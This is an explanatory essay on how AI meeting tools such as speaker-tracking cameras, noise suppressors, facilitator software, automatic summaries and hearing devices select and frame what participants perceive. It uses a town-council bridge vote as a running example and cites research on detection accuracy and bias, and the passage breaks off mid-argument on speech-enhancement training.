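# AI systems that curate what people see and hear in their own discussions

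## What it means for an AI system to curate a discussion

Software now shapes many discussions between people. Meeting-room cameras pick who fills the screen, noise suppressors clean up the sound, AI facilitators propose who should talk next, and automatic summaries become the version that absent colleagues read. On social media, ranked feeds influence which posts millions of strangers see from one another. All of these systems curate, meaning they make choices that change what participants perceive of one another's contributions. These choices matter most in deliberation, which is discussion where people exchange reasons to form a judgement or reach a decision.

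People don't expect a feed to show them every post on a social network, but people at a meeting generally expect to hear what everyone else there hears.

### A council meeting, seen from home

Suppose a town council in California has to decide whether to close a road bridge for a year of repairs. One councillor, Hale, attends by video and will vote. Four people speak in the chamber. Dunne, who owns a bakery beside the bridge, opposes closure. Pratt, a retired engineer with a quiet voice, disputes Dunne's figures. Vu wants the bridge closed at once, and Ibarra would support closure if the council finds an ambulance route first.

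The chamber has cameras like those that ITPro Today's *Intelligent Meeting Rooms* describes, where an "AI director" follows a speaker from one camera to the next and cuts to the best shot. The software depends on active speaker detection, which uses sound and image to decide which visible person is talking. Dunne says that forty-ton trucks cross the bridge every day without trouble. Pratt, in the third row, shakes his head and says "the limit's eighteen." His remark is too short to trigger a cut. Everyone in the room turns to look at him, but Hale sees only a close-up of Dunne and doesn't see anyone contradict her.

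Noise suppression also changes what Hale hears, by removing any sound that a model does not class as wanted speech. It removes the noise of the air conditioning, which Hale is glad about. But it also removes the murmur that goes round the room when Vu describes concrete falling next to a parked car, and the quiet ends of some of Pratt's sentences when he finally gets a turn. As a result, Hale misses the number eighteen a second time and cannot tell that the people in the room took Vu seriously.

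A facilitator is a person or an AI that manages a discussion without being a party to it. This council's facilitator is a program that keeps the speaking queue and posts prompts on a screen. Ibarra asks the fire chief how long an ambulance would need for the detour. Before the chief can answer, the program posts a prompt saying that time is short and the meeting should turn to costs. The meeting moves on to costs, and no one, including Hale, ever gets the chief's answer.

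Near the end, Hale loses connection for ten minutes and catches up from the automatic summary. The software produced it by dividing the recording by speaker (diarization), transcribing the speech and condensing the transcript. The summary lists Ibarra as a supporter of closure but omits the condition. It records Pratt's contribution as "raised technical concerns".

Each product did roughly what its buyer wanted, so no technician would log a fault. But Hale votes based on a version of the discussion that differs from the one in the chamber, and has no access to the unprocessed record, meaning the original sound, image and text.

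### Selection, enhancement, suppression and framing

A few words cover what happened to Hale.

- *Selection* is choosing which speaker or contribution to present at all. The camera software selected Dunne over Pratt.
- *Enhancement* makes a contribution clearer or more prominent, and *suppression* makes it fainter or absent. They tend to come together, because raising one voice lowers the others relative to it.
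- *Framing* is presenting a contribution in a particular shot, wording, order or context. "Technical concerns" is a framing of "the limit's eighteen", and it loses the fact that Pratt was contradicting somebody.

Framing can start before anyone has spoken. Open Council Network's *Human Resources Committee* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of a committee meeting in Sunderland, England, written before the meeting by an organisation independent of the council and labelled as such. The label is accurate, but readers still got a picture of the meeting before it took place. They learned which items to look out for and that the public part would probably be brief.

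*Steering* is a shift in the group's decision that the system causes, rather than the participants. A system can curate a discussion without steering it. Hale, for example, might have voted the same way after hearing every word. Only experiments can show how often curation changes a decision.

### Classifiers, ranking systems and language models

Three sorts of program do most of this work, and they go wrong in different ways.

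A classifier sorts inputs into categories. Developers typically train it on examples that people have labelled, and it learns to compute a score for new ones, such as how likely it is that a half-second of audio contains speech. A threshold turns the score into a decision. Raising the threshold removes more of the air conditioning noise but also more of Pratt's speech. Where quiet speech and background noise receive similar scores, no threshold can remove all the noise and keep all the speech, so whoever sets it decides which mistake listeners will have to accept.

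A ranking system also computes scores, but uses them to put items in order. The score might estimate how likely a user is to click on a post, or how closely a question fits the agenda. Whether an item is shown depends on its position relative to the rest, so a good question can be left out because twelve others scored slightly higher and the screen had room for ten.

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word fragment, then trained further to follow instructions. Given a transcript and a request for a summary, it generates new sentences fragment by fragment, selecting and framing the content at the same time. The process doesn't require a list of what the summary omits, so someone has to compare the summary with the transcript to find Ibarra's missing condition.

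### Shared and private curation

Curation is *shared* when all participants receive the same altered version and *private* when each receives a different one. The facilitator's prompt about costs was shared. It deprived everyone of the fire chief's answer, but everyone saw it happen and Ibarra could have objected. Hale's sound and picture, by contrast, were curated privately. A hybrid meeting falls between the two, since all the remote listeners may receive one processed stream while the people in the room hear the original, giving the two groups different meetings without any personalisation.

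Curating a discussion matters beyond the loss of a few words because it can affect common ground, which is what linguists and philosophers call the things people in a conversation take themselves to share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argued that people cannot even begin to coordinate on content without assuming a vast amount of common ground. Common ground requires more than everyone having the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives a simple example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had written to them jointly, her visit would have been common ground between them.

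Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, sets out a definition, due to the philosopher David Lewis, that shows where private curation does its damage. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group if there is some basis *b* such that:

1. each member has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to each member that they all have information that *b* holds;
3. *b* indicates to each member that *p*.

Let *p* be that Pratt disputes the weight limit, and *b* that he said so aloud at the meeting. The first condition fails for Hale, who never heard him. If the people in the chamber know that the remote stream drops things, they can no longer infer from hearing Pratt that Hale heard him too, so the second condition fails even when Hale did. If they don't know, they go on wrongly assuming that everyone heard the same thing. When Ibarra says "given what Pratt told us", Hale can't identify what Ibarra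 is referring to. Hale doesn't respond to the number eighteen, and the people in the chamber may well take the silence for indifference.

Even identical streams would not fully fix this, because once people know that each of them receives a version made separately, they are in the same position as Fred and Barney. An open statement helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student already knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that only she knows until one of them says it aloud. A chair who repeats Pratt's figure and asks the remote members to confirm it has the same effect.

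People normally do this repair work without noticing. Listeners say "uh-huh" or "what?", and speakers treat these responses as evidence of whether a point got across, a process Clark calls grounding. A suppressor can easily misclassify such short responses as clutter. A listener whose responses never reach the speaker is much like an overhearer. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025), a paper on AI models that process images and text, points out that overhearers are at a disadvantage because they cannot ground meaning with the speakers.

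In the 1980s, a group at Xerox PARC, a research laboratory in California, tried showing everyone in a meeting the same thing. They built an experimental meeting room with networked computers on the principle "What You See Is What I See". *WYSIWIS Revised* (Stefik, Bobrow and colleagues, 1987) reported that the principle was crucial but unworkable when strictly enforced. For example, everyone's cursors flickered on everyone's screen. The group relaxed the principle by sharing only some of what was on the display, allowing delays, limiting some views to subgroups, and letting the same material look different to different people. Mixing private and public windows then caused new problems. One person would move a shared window and unknowingly cover a colleague's private work, or point at something and have the pointer land on the wrong part of another screen. A later design note, *WYSIWITYS*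 ("what you see is what I think you see"), concluded that systems should give cues about what other participants are seeing. Hybrid meeting rooms have the same problem, and so does Pratt, who has no cue about what reaches Hale.

Private curation can also do much more than drop words. *Transformed Social Interaction* (Bailenson, Beall and colleagues, 2004) describes virtual meetings in which software alters a person's behaviour before it reaches each listener. In a physical room, someone who looks at one listener 70 percent of the time has at most 30 percent left for another. An avatar can appear to hold eye contact with both for most of the conversation, or to look away from a person its owner is watching. In a pilot study, 41 undergraduates faced two avatars, one showing a real person's head movements and the other replaying the student's own movements after a delay. Although the students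 knew that one was a mimic, they identified the human only 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The trials lasted 16 or 32 seconds and allowed no speech, so the result is weak evidence of how long people would be fooled in a real discussion, but it is a reason not to assume that they would notice.

### Where curation stops

Content moderation also fits the bare definition of curation, since removing a remark changes what others perceive. But a moderator removes a remark because it breaks a published rule, which the remark's author can read and dispute. Pratt broke no rule. A system that drops remarks as "off topic" without a written definition of the topic is curating, whatever its maker calls it.

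An AI that argues a position adds its own contribution and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The distinction between arguing and curating is less clear in an experiment by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. The experiment had 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In one condition, a language model argued by posting counterarguments to the emerging consensus. In another, the junior could also send the model a private message, which it paraphrased and posted as its own among its counterarguments, so that nobody could tell them apart. This is an extreme form of framing because it changes both the wording and the apparent author. The juniors took part more and felt less safe.

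Translation aims to convey everything a speaker said to listeners who might otherwise understand none of it, whereas a summary leaves things out by design. *Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025), a report by Google's Jigsaw unit and professional facilitators, discusses the possibility of translation software that also adjusts tone. This would weaken the distinction between translation and curation, because softening an angry speaker's words for listeners in another language is a form of framing.

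A hearing aid that makes every sound louder does not select among speakers, so it does not curate. One that uses beamforming, which combines several microphones to strengthen sound from one direction, does curate, though only for the wearer. Calling this curation is not a criticism. The wearer picked the device and can turn it off, and that control affects whether the curation is troubling, but not whether it occurs.

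When Dunne presses a mute button herself, the software only carries out her decision. If the software mutes her because a dog is barking, the system is making the choice, and this counts as suppression. An icon that shows everyone she is muted at least preserves common ground, since the others know they are not hearing her.

A chair who calls on speakers selects them just as the facilitator software does, but in full view of the room, and people can complain to the chair. Software can enter this process unnoticed. At the Malibu City Council meeting on August 24, 2026, people in the room handed the clerk a form if they wanted to speak, while remote participants raised a hand in Zoom. Someone has to merge two such queues. If a program ranks the names and the chair reads them out from a private screen, the chair appears to choose the order, although the program largely chose it. *Designing AI-Supported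 Focus Groups* (2026) distinguishes AI that supports a moderator backstage from a visible co-host whose interventions are part of the shared conversational record.

The agent in *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) gave people private feedback on how they behaved in meetings, because participants had said they preferred it that way. This made the system more acceptable but less effective, and its designers concluded that a display the whole group could see would put more pressure on people who talk too much.

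### The people who used to do this

Each of these systems takes over some of the work of a person who had norms to follow. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual many American assemblies use, a chair gives preference to people who have not yet spoken on a question, alternates between the two sides where possible, and in larger assemblies stays out of the debate while presiding. A member who thinks a ruling is wrong can appeal to the whole assembly. These rules reflect one of several competing ideas of neutrality.

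Camera directors also have norms, at least in parliaments. The House of Commons in London asks for a full, balanced, fair and accurate account of its proceedings. This standard leaves the director plenty of discretion, but a member can cite it in a complaint. Pratt has no comparable standard to cite, and he cannot see from the third row which shot went out.

Minute-takers traditionally record what a body did, such as its motions and votes, and leave out most of what people said. The body corrects and approves the minutes at a later meeting. For example, the Sunderland committee meeting in Open Council Network's summary was due to start with the minutes of the previous meeting. An automatic summary mostly characterises what people said, which is where disputes about wording arise, and people may act on it within minutes.

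Facilitators agree less about their job. Of the 22 whom Beacock and Saltz interviewed, some saw themselves as conductors and others as referees, and some stepped in mainly to keep a group from deciding too soon. They liked the idea of having a live AI overview of the conversation for their own use, but warned, based on professional judgement rather than measured effects, that showing it to participants could bias reactions or steer the outcome. They also thought participants should be able to endorse or challenge AI summaries, but worried that too much text would overwhelm people during a discussion.

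## How cameras and hearing devices select who is seen and heard

A camera director in a parliament finds the next speaker by watching and listening. A speaker-tracking camera finds the speaker through a series of estimates, and if one step misses a person, no later step can recover them. Some hearing devices now make a similar choice for a single wearer, using only sound.

### From a sound to a shot

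*Multimodal active speaker detection and virtual cinematography for video conferencing* (Cutler, Mehran and colleagues, 2020) described a complete system built at Microsoft. The device filmed the whole room with one wide-angle camera and cropped that picture to make close-ups. The camera didn't move, so it was less distracting to people in the room, but they couldn't tell by looking at it who was on screen.

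The first job is to estimate where a sound comes from. The device had four microphones in a row 215 millimetres wide, and a voice from one side reaches the nearest microphone slightly before the others. For two microphones a distance $d$ apart, and a distant speaker at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, the delay is

$$\tau = \frac{d \sin\theta}{c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. Across the full row the delay is never more than about 0.63 milliseconds. By comparing the four signals, the software computes how probable it is that the sound came from each direction. A loud voice in a quiet room gives one clear peak. Pratt's quiet voice gives a lower one, which an echo or a fan can match, and if Dunne is talking at the same time her peak will probably be the highest.

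The same delays make beamforming possible. Software shifts the signals so that sound from one direction lines up, then averages them. A voice from that direction keeps its full strength, while sounds from elsewhere partly cancel. The software needs a direction before it can aim the beam, so beamforming doesn't solve the problem of finding Pratt, and aiming the beam at Dunne makes Pratt even fainter.

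Next the software looks for people. Cutler and colleagues ran a face detector on the picture and used a depth camera to locate the table and set the zoom. *A Real-Time Active Speaker Detection System Integrating an Audio-Visual Signal* (Gurvich, Leichter and colleagues, 2023) describes a later Microsoft device that stands in the middle of the table and films in all directions. It searches for new heads in one part of the picture at a time and follows those it has already found.

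The next step is active speaker detection, in which a neural network classes each person as speaking or silent 7.5 times a second. It uses three successive images of the person's face, the last 300 milliseconds of sound from seven microphones, and the position of the head. Gurvich and colleagues tested the network on 22 half-hour meetings and reported its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of speech it misses equals the share of silence it mistakes for speech. With images alone, the rate was 9.3 percent. With sound alone, and no head positions, it was 42.3 percent, not much better than guessing, because the network had no way to tell whose voice it was processing. With images, sound and positions together, it was 6.0 percent.

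The six percent error rate applies to each silent person separately. When one of fourteen people in a room is talking, software running at that threshold would wrongly class an average of 0.8 silent people as speaking at any given moment. Video that cut to each of them would be unwatchable, so the system needs a switching rule that waits for more evidence before changing shots.

Cutler and colleagues' program could hold the current shot, adjust it, cut to a new target or zoom out, and they tuned it for the best viewer ratings. For the trade-press article *Meeting room tracking systems*, Milligan asked manufacturers about their rules. Joel Mulpeter of Crestron recommended waiting for about two seconds of speech before switching to someone, though customers can change the setting. When several people talk, Crestron's system normally favours whoever spoke last. An installer can also give "personal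 priority" to a seat, such as the chief executive's. Remote viewers would have no obvious way to tell that this setting was on.

Cameras zoom out when no single person is the right choice. James Spencer of Jabra told Milligan that the company's cameras do this when two people talk back and forth across a table. A wide shot keeps everyone's reactions in the picture, but Cutler and colleagues pointed out that faces in an uncropped view of a conference room are too small to recognise reliably on a smartphone.

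### Soft voices, short remarks and silent reactions

Pratt's soft voice puts him at a disadvantage because it makes his direction harder to estimate. His remark "the limit's eighteen" is also short. It takes about a second to say, so under a two-second rule the camera stays on Dunne even if the detector recognises every syllable.

Detectors could not have picked up his head shake, because they learn from labels that exclude it. In *Revisiting Active Speaker Detection*, Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a test called UniTalk from 44.5 hours of online video in which annotators marked who was speaking in each frame. Speech included "yes", "no" and even "um", but not nodding, waving, laughing or sighing. This is a sensible definition of speaking, but it becomes a problem when a product uses it to decide who is worth seeing. Mulpeter said that Crestron would like to track small movements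 one day but had yet to see it done well, since the cameras jiggled around and distracted people.

The usual scores don't measure these losses. Cutler and colleagues called a shot acceptable if it showed a speaker, or showed any person when nobody was speaking. Their system did this 96.5 percent of the time in rooms for six or fewer people and 90.4 percent of the time in rooms for more than sixteen. Cutting to Pratt while he shakes his head at Dunne counts as a mistake under this definition. The viewers' rating form also listed "annoying framing of multiple people when there was only one speaker" as a possible complaint.

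Viewers gave the software an average of 3.8 out of 5, against 4.1 for an expert human editor. That is a good result for automatic editing, but the viewers were judging how well they could follow one-minute clips, and they had no reason to mark a video down for leaving out a reaction they never saw. They did complain that the software often failed to show the whiteboard while somebody was writing on it.

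Scores that count frames or seconds also give short remarks almost no weight. Suppose someone makes twenty one-second remarks during half an hour of continuous talk. A camera that missed all twenty and showed everybody else perfectly would be right 98.9 percent of the time, but that person's miss rate, the share of their speaking turns that the system fails to present, would be 100 percent.

Accuracy also falls on harder scenes. Leading detectors score above 95 on a standard test made from films. A score of 100 would mean ranking every speaking face above every silent one. On UniTalk the best detector scored 83.2. On scenes that combined at least two difficulties, such as a noisy room and a crowded picture, it scored 77.9, and this fell to 64.8 when Nguyen and colleagues trained it on films instead. A council chamber with a full public gallery is probably closer to the hard scenes than to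 a film, where the operator has already pointed the camera at the speaker.

### Whose faces the software finds

Many detectors choose only among the faces that an earlier program has found. *Audio-Visual Talker Localization in Video for Spatial Sound Reproduction* (2024) compared such detectors with a method that locates speech using several microphones. The face-based detectors failed whenever they had no face to work with. The microphone method could detect speakers who were hidden from view, and it missed roughly half as much speech as TalkNet, one of the face-based detectors. In *A Light Weight Model for Active Speaker Detection* (2023), every method tested did worse as faces got smaller, which puts people sitting far from the camera at a disadvantage.

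When people in a discussion turn toward the person they are answering, a camera may see them in profile, which can make their faces harder to detect. In *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022), Mittal, Thakral and colleagues tested four face detectors on 288 faces they had labelled by hand. MTCNN, a widely used detector, found 66 percent of frontal faces and 36 percent of faces in profile. BlazeFace, a lightweight detector from Google, found 54 percent of frontal faces and 20 percent of profiles. The other two found 76 and 80 percent of profiles, so a manufacturer's choice of detector can make a large difference. The test included few profile faces, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but all four detectors did worse on profiles than on frontal faces.

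Settings that nobody thinks of as policy can also have large effects. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that one face finder found no face in 14.9 percent of images, and that adding a second finder cut this to 3.4 percent. Another system failed on 22 percent of images at its default minimum distance between the eyes and on 3.3 percent at a lower one. These were forensic images, many of them from security cameras, so the rates don't transfer to a meeting room. But the same mechanism applies there, and a minimum face size chosen to save computing time can determine whether the camera detects people in the back row.

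In face and person detection generally, these failures fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. Mittal and colleagues found that all four detectors located women's faces more often than men's. At their loosest standard for a match, the gap was 13 percentage points for MTCNN and 5 for RetinaFace, a more accurate detector. They also found that part of the gap came from the measuring method. A detection counted only if the detector's box overlapped enough with a box that a person had drawn. The human-drawn boxes were loose and the detectors' boxes were tight, so some faces that the detectors had located well counted as misses. Accuracy also differed between skin tones, but the groups detected more accurately varied by detector.

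Larger studies suggest that performance varies with age and skin tone. In *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) tested vision models on 32,000 images of 50,000 people and found that detection varied with perceived demographic attributes. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 images of 1,981 consenting people in 81 countries and areas, and used them to test face detection and seven other narrow vision tasks. They reported lower performance for older people, which they described as a previously undocumented bias. *FHIBE*, a companion article named after the image collection, adds that models tended to do better on younger and lighter-skinned people, though results varied by model and task.

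The most important question here is whether speaker-tracking cameras miss some groups' speaking turns more often, but there appears to be no published test of active speaker detection by gender or skin tone. Nguyen and colleagues recorded that the people in UniTalk were 44 percent White, 34 percent Asian and 22 percent Black, but broke their scores down by language, noise and crowding. Gurvich and colleagues recruited equal numbers of men and women with a variety of accents, but published a single error rate for the whole group.

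A method from speech recognition could be used to test whether active speaker detectors treat faces unequally. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) describes artificial videos that systematically combine faces with voice recordings and synchronise the lips, using 50 faces for each combination of gender and ethnicity. If a system's output changes when only the face differs, the face must be responsible. Testing detectors on videos like these would separate unequal treatment from the effects of bad microphone placement, which a test on ordinary meetings can't easily do.

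### How cropping amplifies small differences

The best-documented case of software choosing which person to show is Twitter's automatic photo cropping. In September 2020, users complained that the site's previews showed lighter-skinned people and cropped out darker-skinned ones. Three of the company's researchers investigated and found systematic disparities (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, *Image Cropping on Twitter*, 2021). The cropping model scored each part of a photo for saliency, meaning how strongly it tends to attract people's gaze, then centred the crop as nearly as possible on the highest-scoring point.

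Yee and colleagues found that this last step can make a disparity worse, an effect they called *argmax bias*. If one face scores 0.51 and another 0.49, a preview with room for one face shows the first and omits the second. If the same slight advantage recurs in a thousand photos, the second person is missing from all thousand previews. A meeting camera that gives its only close-up to the highest-scoring head could likewise turn a small difference in detection scores into a large difference in screen time. Showing the top two or three people would reduce the effect but not the difference in scores.

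They recommended dropping saliency-based cropping and giving users more control. In May 2021 Twitter's phone apps began to show single photos of ordinary proportions uncropped. The researchers also argued that fairness statistics alone could not capture the harm, since a crop can demean the person it shows, for example by centring on a woman's body instead of her head. A meeting camera could likewise give everyone equal screen time and still show some people from behind.

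Photo previews are static, and nobody deliberates by looking at them, so the study doesn't show how a crop affects a decision. Better evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist G. Daniel Lassiter and colleagues began in the 1980s, in which people watched the same police interview confession filmed from different angles. Viewers who saw mainly the suspect judged the confession more voluntary than viewers who saw the suspect and the interrogator equally. The words were identical, so the framing alone had shifted the judgement. Later experiments found the same effect in judges and police officers.

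A council meeting differs from an interrogation in ways that might matter, since Hale can ask questions and is weighing arguments about a bridge rather than deciding whether somebody spoke freely. The experiments make it plausible that a long close-up of Dunne would lead Hale to see her as driving the discussion, but they don't show that it would change Hale's vote.

### A hearing device that infers the wearer's partners

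In a crowded room, people often struggle to follow a conversation because too many others are talking. With conventional hearing devices, the wearer has to pick a direction or a speaker. *Proactive Hearing Assistants that Isolate Egocentric Conversations* (Hu, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at the University of Washington that automatically identifies who is talking with the wearer and suppresses all other voices.

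It relies on a regularity of conversation. People who are talking together mostly alternate, and they overlap only a little. Someone at the next table starts and stops without regard to what the wearer is doing. The device uses the wearer's own speech as an anchor and looks for the voices that fit around it:

1. Microphones at both ears record everything. A beamformer aimed at the wearer's mouth extracts the wearer's own voice.
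2. Once a second, a slow model takes that voice together with the full mixture of sound. It uses the earlier course of the conversation to compute an embedding, a set of numbers that summarises the pattern of turn-taking.
3. Every 12.5 milliseconds, a fast model takes the newest slice of sound and the latest embedding, and outputs the wearer's conversation without the other voices.

The work is split between two models because a partner's voice has to reach the ear within a few hundredths of a second or the delay becomes noticeable, and a small chip cannot analyse several minutes of conversation that quickly. The fast model took an average of 8.9 milliseconds to process each 12.5-millisecond slice of audio on a small, low-power computer. The slow model can run on a phone, but it is always a second behind.

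To say how well this works, Hu and colleagues used the *scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio*, or SI-SDR. Let $s$ be a clean recording of the partner's voice and $\hat{s}$ the device's output, both written as lists of sound samples. Then

$$\text{SI-SDR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert \alpha s\rVert^2}{\lVert \alpha s-\hat{s}\rVert^2}, \qquad \alpha=\frac{\hat{s}^{T}s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}$$

The factor $\alpha$ adjusts the volume of the clean voice to fit the output as closely as possible. The top of the fraction is then the energy of the voice in the output, and the bottom is the energy of everything else, including leftover noise and any distortion of the voice. A result of 10 decibels means the voice has ten times as much energy as everything else.

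The scaling prevents a program from improving its score just by changing the volume. *SDR* (Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues, 2018) considers a recording in which voice and noise are equally strong. On the plain signal-to-noise ratio, a program can gain 3 decibels by halving the volume of the whole recording, which doesn't help the listener. Because SI-SDR doesn't change with volume, it also doesn't show when a voice has become too faint, so a device that reproduced Pratt perfectly at a tenth of his volume would get the highest possible score.

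SI-SDR doesn't measure how well listeners understand speech either. *Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning. The Case of Speaker Isolation* (2024) notes that it penalises distortions that leave speech perfectly intelligible, and that one brief glitch can lower the score for a whole recording.

Hu and colleagues reported the improvement in SI-SDR, which is the value for the output minus the value for the untreated mixture. A positive value means the device made the partner's voice cleaner. By this measure, the system does use turn-taking. Without the slow model, the improvement in one set of artificial conversations fell from 12.5 to 1.5 decibels. When the researchers randomly shifted the pauses between utterances, performance dropped steadily as the shifts grew. They had trained the system on English speakers, but it also made the partner's voice cleaner in Mandarin and Japanese conversations.

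The more realistic test used 6.8 hours of conversation that 11 people recorded with microphones at their ears. The researchers mixed each conversation with a separate one between other people. They counted a turn as correct if the device improved the partner's voice, and did so by more than it improved any voice from the other conversation.

| People in the conversation, including the wearer | Right voice improved most | Wrong voice improved most | No voice improved |
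|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 85.0% | 1.1% | 13.9% |
| Three | 73.4% | 3.7% | 22.9% |

The last column, which follows from the other two, matters most for a discussion. The device seldom lets in a stranger's voice. It usually fails by not helping the wearer hear someone they are talking to, which happens in nearly a quarter of turns once there is a third person. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to their training data, in which all the three-person turn-taking was artificial, and expect real examples to help. Most meetings have more than three people. The system maintained its performance with four and five speakers, but only in artificial conversations.

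In a separate test, 11 people listened to recorded conversations with and without the processing and rated the processed version 4.3 out of 5 overall, against 1.9 for the original. That is a large benefit, particularly for anyone who would otherwise avoid noisy gatherings. But the device processed recordings in both tests, so neither test shows how people would adapt to wearing it during a live discussion.

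### Listeners, latecomers and people who interrupt

The hearing device takes a moment to pick up each new turn. In the realistic test, the average improvement was 4.8 decibels during the first two seconds of a partner's turn and at least 8 decibels after that. A remark like "the limit's eighteen" is over before the device reaches full strength. Both the hearing device and the meeting camera put objections that last only a second at a disadvantage, even though they were built on different principles by people with different aims.

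The University of Washington (2025) said that the hearing device is likely to struggle when people talk over one another or speak in long monologues. A person who cuts in to dispute a figure breaks the turn-taking pattern that the device uses to recognise a conversation partner. Hu and colleagues also caution that turn-taking differs between languages and cultures and that the system may need adjusting for them. If so, the device might work less well for groups who normally overlap more when they talk, though nobody seems to have measured this.

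Silence is a bigger problem for deliberation. Hu and colleagues show a recording in which the wearer said nothing for more than two minutes. The improvement stayed above 5 decibels while the wearer spoke now and then, but it fell below zero during the long silence, so the partner's voice came out less clean than with no processing. The improvement returned once the wearer spoke again. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but the problem follows from the design, and Hu and colleagues say the device isn't for passive listening.

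Yet good participants in a deliberation spend most of their time listening. If Ibarra wore the device at a crowded public meeting and listened silently to the fire chief's evidence for five minutes, the device might start to treat the chief's voice as background noise. Ibarra could fix this by speaking every minute or so, but that would be an odd thing to ask of people with hearing difficulties, who may already be reluctant to speak when they aren't sure what was said.

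A related difficulty arises when the wearer joins a conversation late, because the device has no anchor until they speak. The realistic test conversations all began with at least three seconds of the wearer's voice, and most of the training conversations began with at least five. The device therefore works best for someone who speaks right away, although it is more polite to listen first and find out what people are talking about.

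When someone other than the wearer joins the wearer's conversation, the device has no history of turns linking that person's voice to the wearer, so it may suppress the first thing the newcomer says. Hu and colleagues tested what happens when a partner leaves to join another conversation. In artificial recordings, the device chose the right voice in 94 to 96 percent of turns and correctly suppressed the person who had left. They didn't test what happens when someone from the other conversation joins the wearer's.

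All of this curation is private, so a conversation partner whose voice the device has suppressed sees the wearer apparently listening a metre away and has no reason to repeat anything. Hu and colleagues suggest a physical button that switches the device off or resets it. This would help a wearer who notices that something is missing, but it would be much less useful to one who doesn't suspect that the device has removed a remark.

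### Aiming by facing someone

Meta took a simpler approach with Conversation Focus, a feature of its AI glasses that amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is facing. Meta released it to early-access users in the United States and Canada in December 2025 (Meta, 2025). According to Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026), a gradual rollout to 21 countries began in the week of June 29, with expanded access for paying subscribers.

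Conversation focus, a feature of Meta's AI glasses, amplifies a speaker's voice and makes it sound slightly brighter to set it apart from the background. The wearer turns it on by voice, in the app or with a touch, and hears a notification. They then set the level by swiping the frame. Meta's *How to use conversation focus on AI glasses* recommends facing the speaker from no more than six feet away. It describes the feature as a tool for people with normal hearing, not a hearing aid.

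This suits a silent listener much better. The wearer can follow a long speech without saying anything, as long as they keep looking at the speaker, and so can a latecomer. But a wearer who watches Dunne gets no help hearing Pratt behind them, and may lose Dunne as well when looking down to take notes. The feature helps with soft voices no more than the camera does, since Meta says it didn't design it to amplify whispers or faint speech in noisy places.

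Meta's help page gives no accuracy figures, so the two devices can't be compared on this. They differ clearly in what a wearer can know about their mistakes. The University of Washington prototype uses noise-cancelling headphones and tries to remove every voice it infers is outside the conversation, and the wearer can't inspect that inference. Meta's Conversation Focus plays the amplified voice through open-ear speakers, so the wearer still hears the rest of the room directly. Someone wearing the glasses might not make out the words "the limit's eighteen", but they could hear that a person behind them had spoken, and could turn round.

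## What noise suppression does to a speaker's voice and standing

Cameras and hearing devices select which people to show or amplify, while a noise suppressor selects among the sounds in one person's voice, keeping some and turning others down thousands of times a second. Even when the camera is on Pratt, the suppressor can cut off the end of a word he says.

### How a suppressor works

Researchers usually call the technique speech enhancement. Hou, Jukić and Kodrasi (2025), in *Generalizability of Predictive and Generative Speech Enhancement Models to Pathological Speakers*, describe the standard method. Software cuts the sound into short overlapping frames and splits each frame into narrow bands of frequency. This gives a grid of cells. In the cell for frequency band $j$ and frame $k$, the microphone signal $Y$ is the sum of the voice $X$ and the noise $N$:

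$$Y(j,k) = X(j,k) + N(j,k)$$

The software has only $Y$. A neural network estimates a gain $M$ between 0 and 1 for each cell, and the software multiplies the cell by it:

$$\hat{X}(j,k) = M(j,k)\,Y(j,k)$$

It then turns the grid back into sound. A gain of 1 leaves a cell unchanged and a gain of 0 silences it. With the settings Hou and colleagues used, a new frame starts every 8 milliseconds and contains 256 cells, so the network estimates 32,000 gains a second.

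Developers create training data by mixing clean speech with noise, so they can compute the correct output for each cell. Traditionally, this is the strength of the clean speech in the cell divided by the strength of the mixture.

Suppose Pratt finally gets his turn and says "the limit is eighteen", letting his voice drop at the end. The last "n" matters because without it "eighteen" sounds much like "eighty", and an eighty-ton limit would support Dunne. The table uses invented numbers for one cell from the vowel and one from the "n". For simplicity, the strengths of voice and noise add up.

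| | Vowel | Final "n" |
|---|---|---|
| Pratt's voice | 8 | 1.5 |
| Ventilation noise | 2 | 2 |
| Microphone signal | 10 | 3.5 |
| Ideal gain | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Gain the network estimates | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Voice that remains | 6.4 | 0.15 |
| Noise that remains | 1.6 | 0.20 |

The network gets the vowel right but treats the "n" as mostly noise. Since a gain turns down everything in its cell, the consonant gets quieter along with the ventilation noise. The vowel was about five times as strong as the "n" in the room and is 43 times as strong in Hale's headphones.

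### Why training favours common voices

The estimate of 0.10 looks like a mistake, but it can be the best answer the training data allows. The network also uses neighbouring cells, yet some cells remain ambiguous. Suppose that 100 training cells look just like the one with Pratt's "n". Seventy-seven contain only ventilation noise, so their ideal gain is 0, and 23 contain a quiet consonant with an ideal gain of 0.43. If training minimises the squared error, the best single gain for all of them is the average:

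$$\frac{77 \times 0 + 23 \times 0.43}{100} \approx 0.10$$

If the training data had more people who let their voices drop, and 60 of the 100 cells contained a consonant, the best gain would be 0.26. This can happen without anyone choosing to disadvantage quiet speakers.

The same arithmetic applies to groups of speakers. Training minimises an average loss, which is a weighted sum of each group's loss $L_g$, where the weight $p_g$ is the group's share of the training data:

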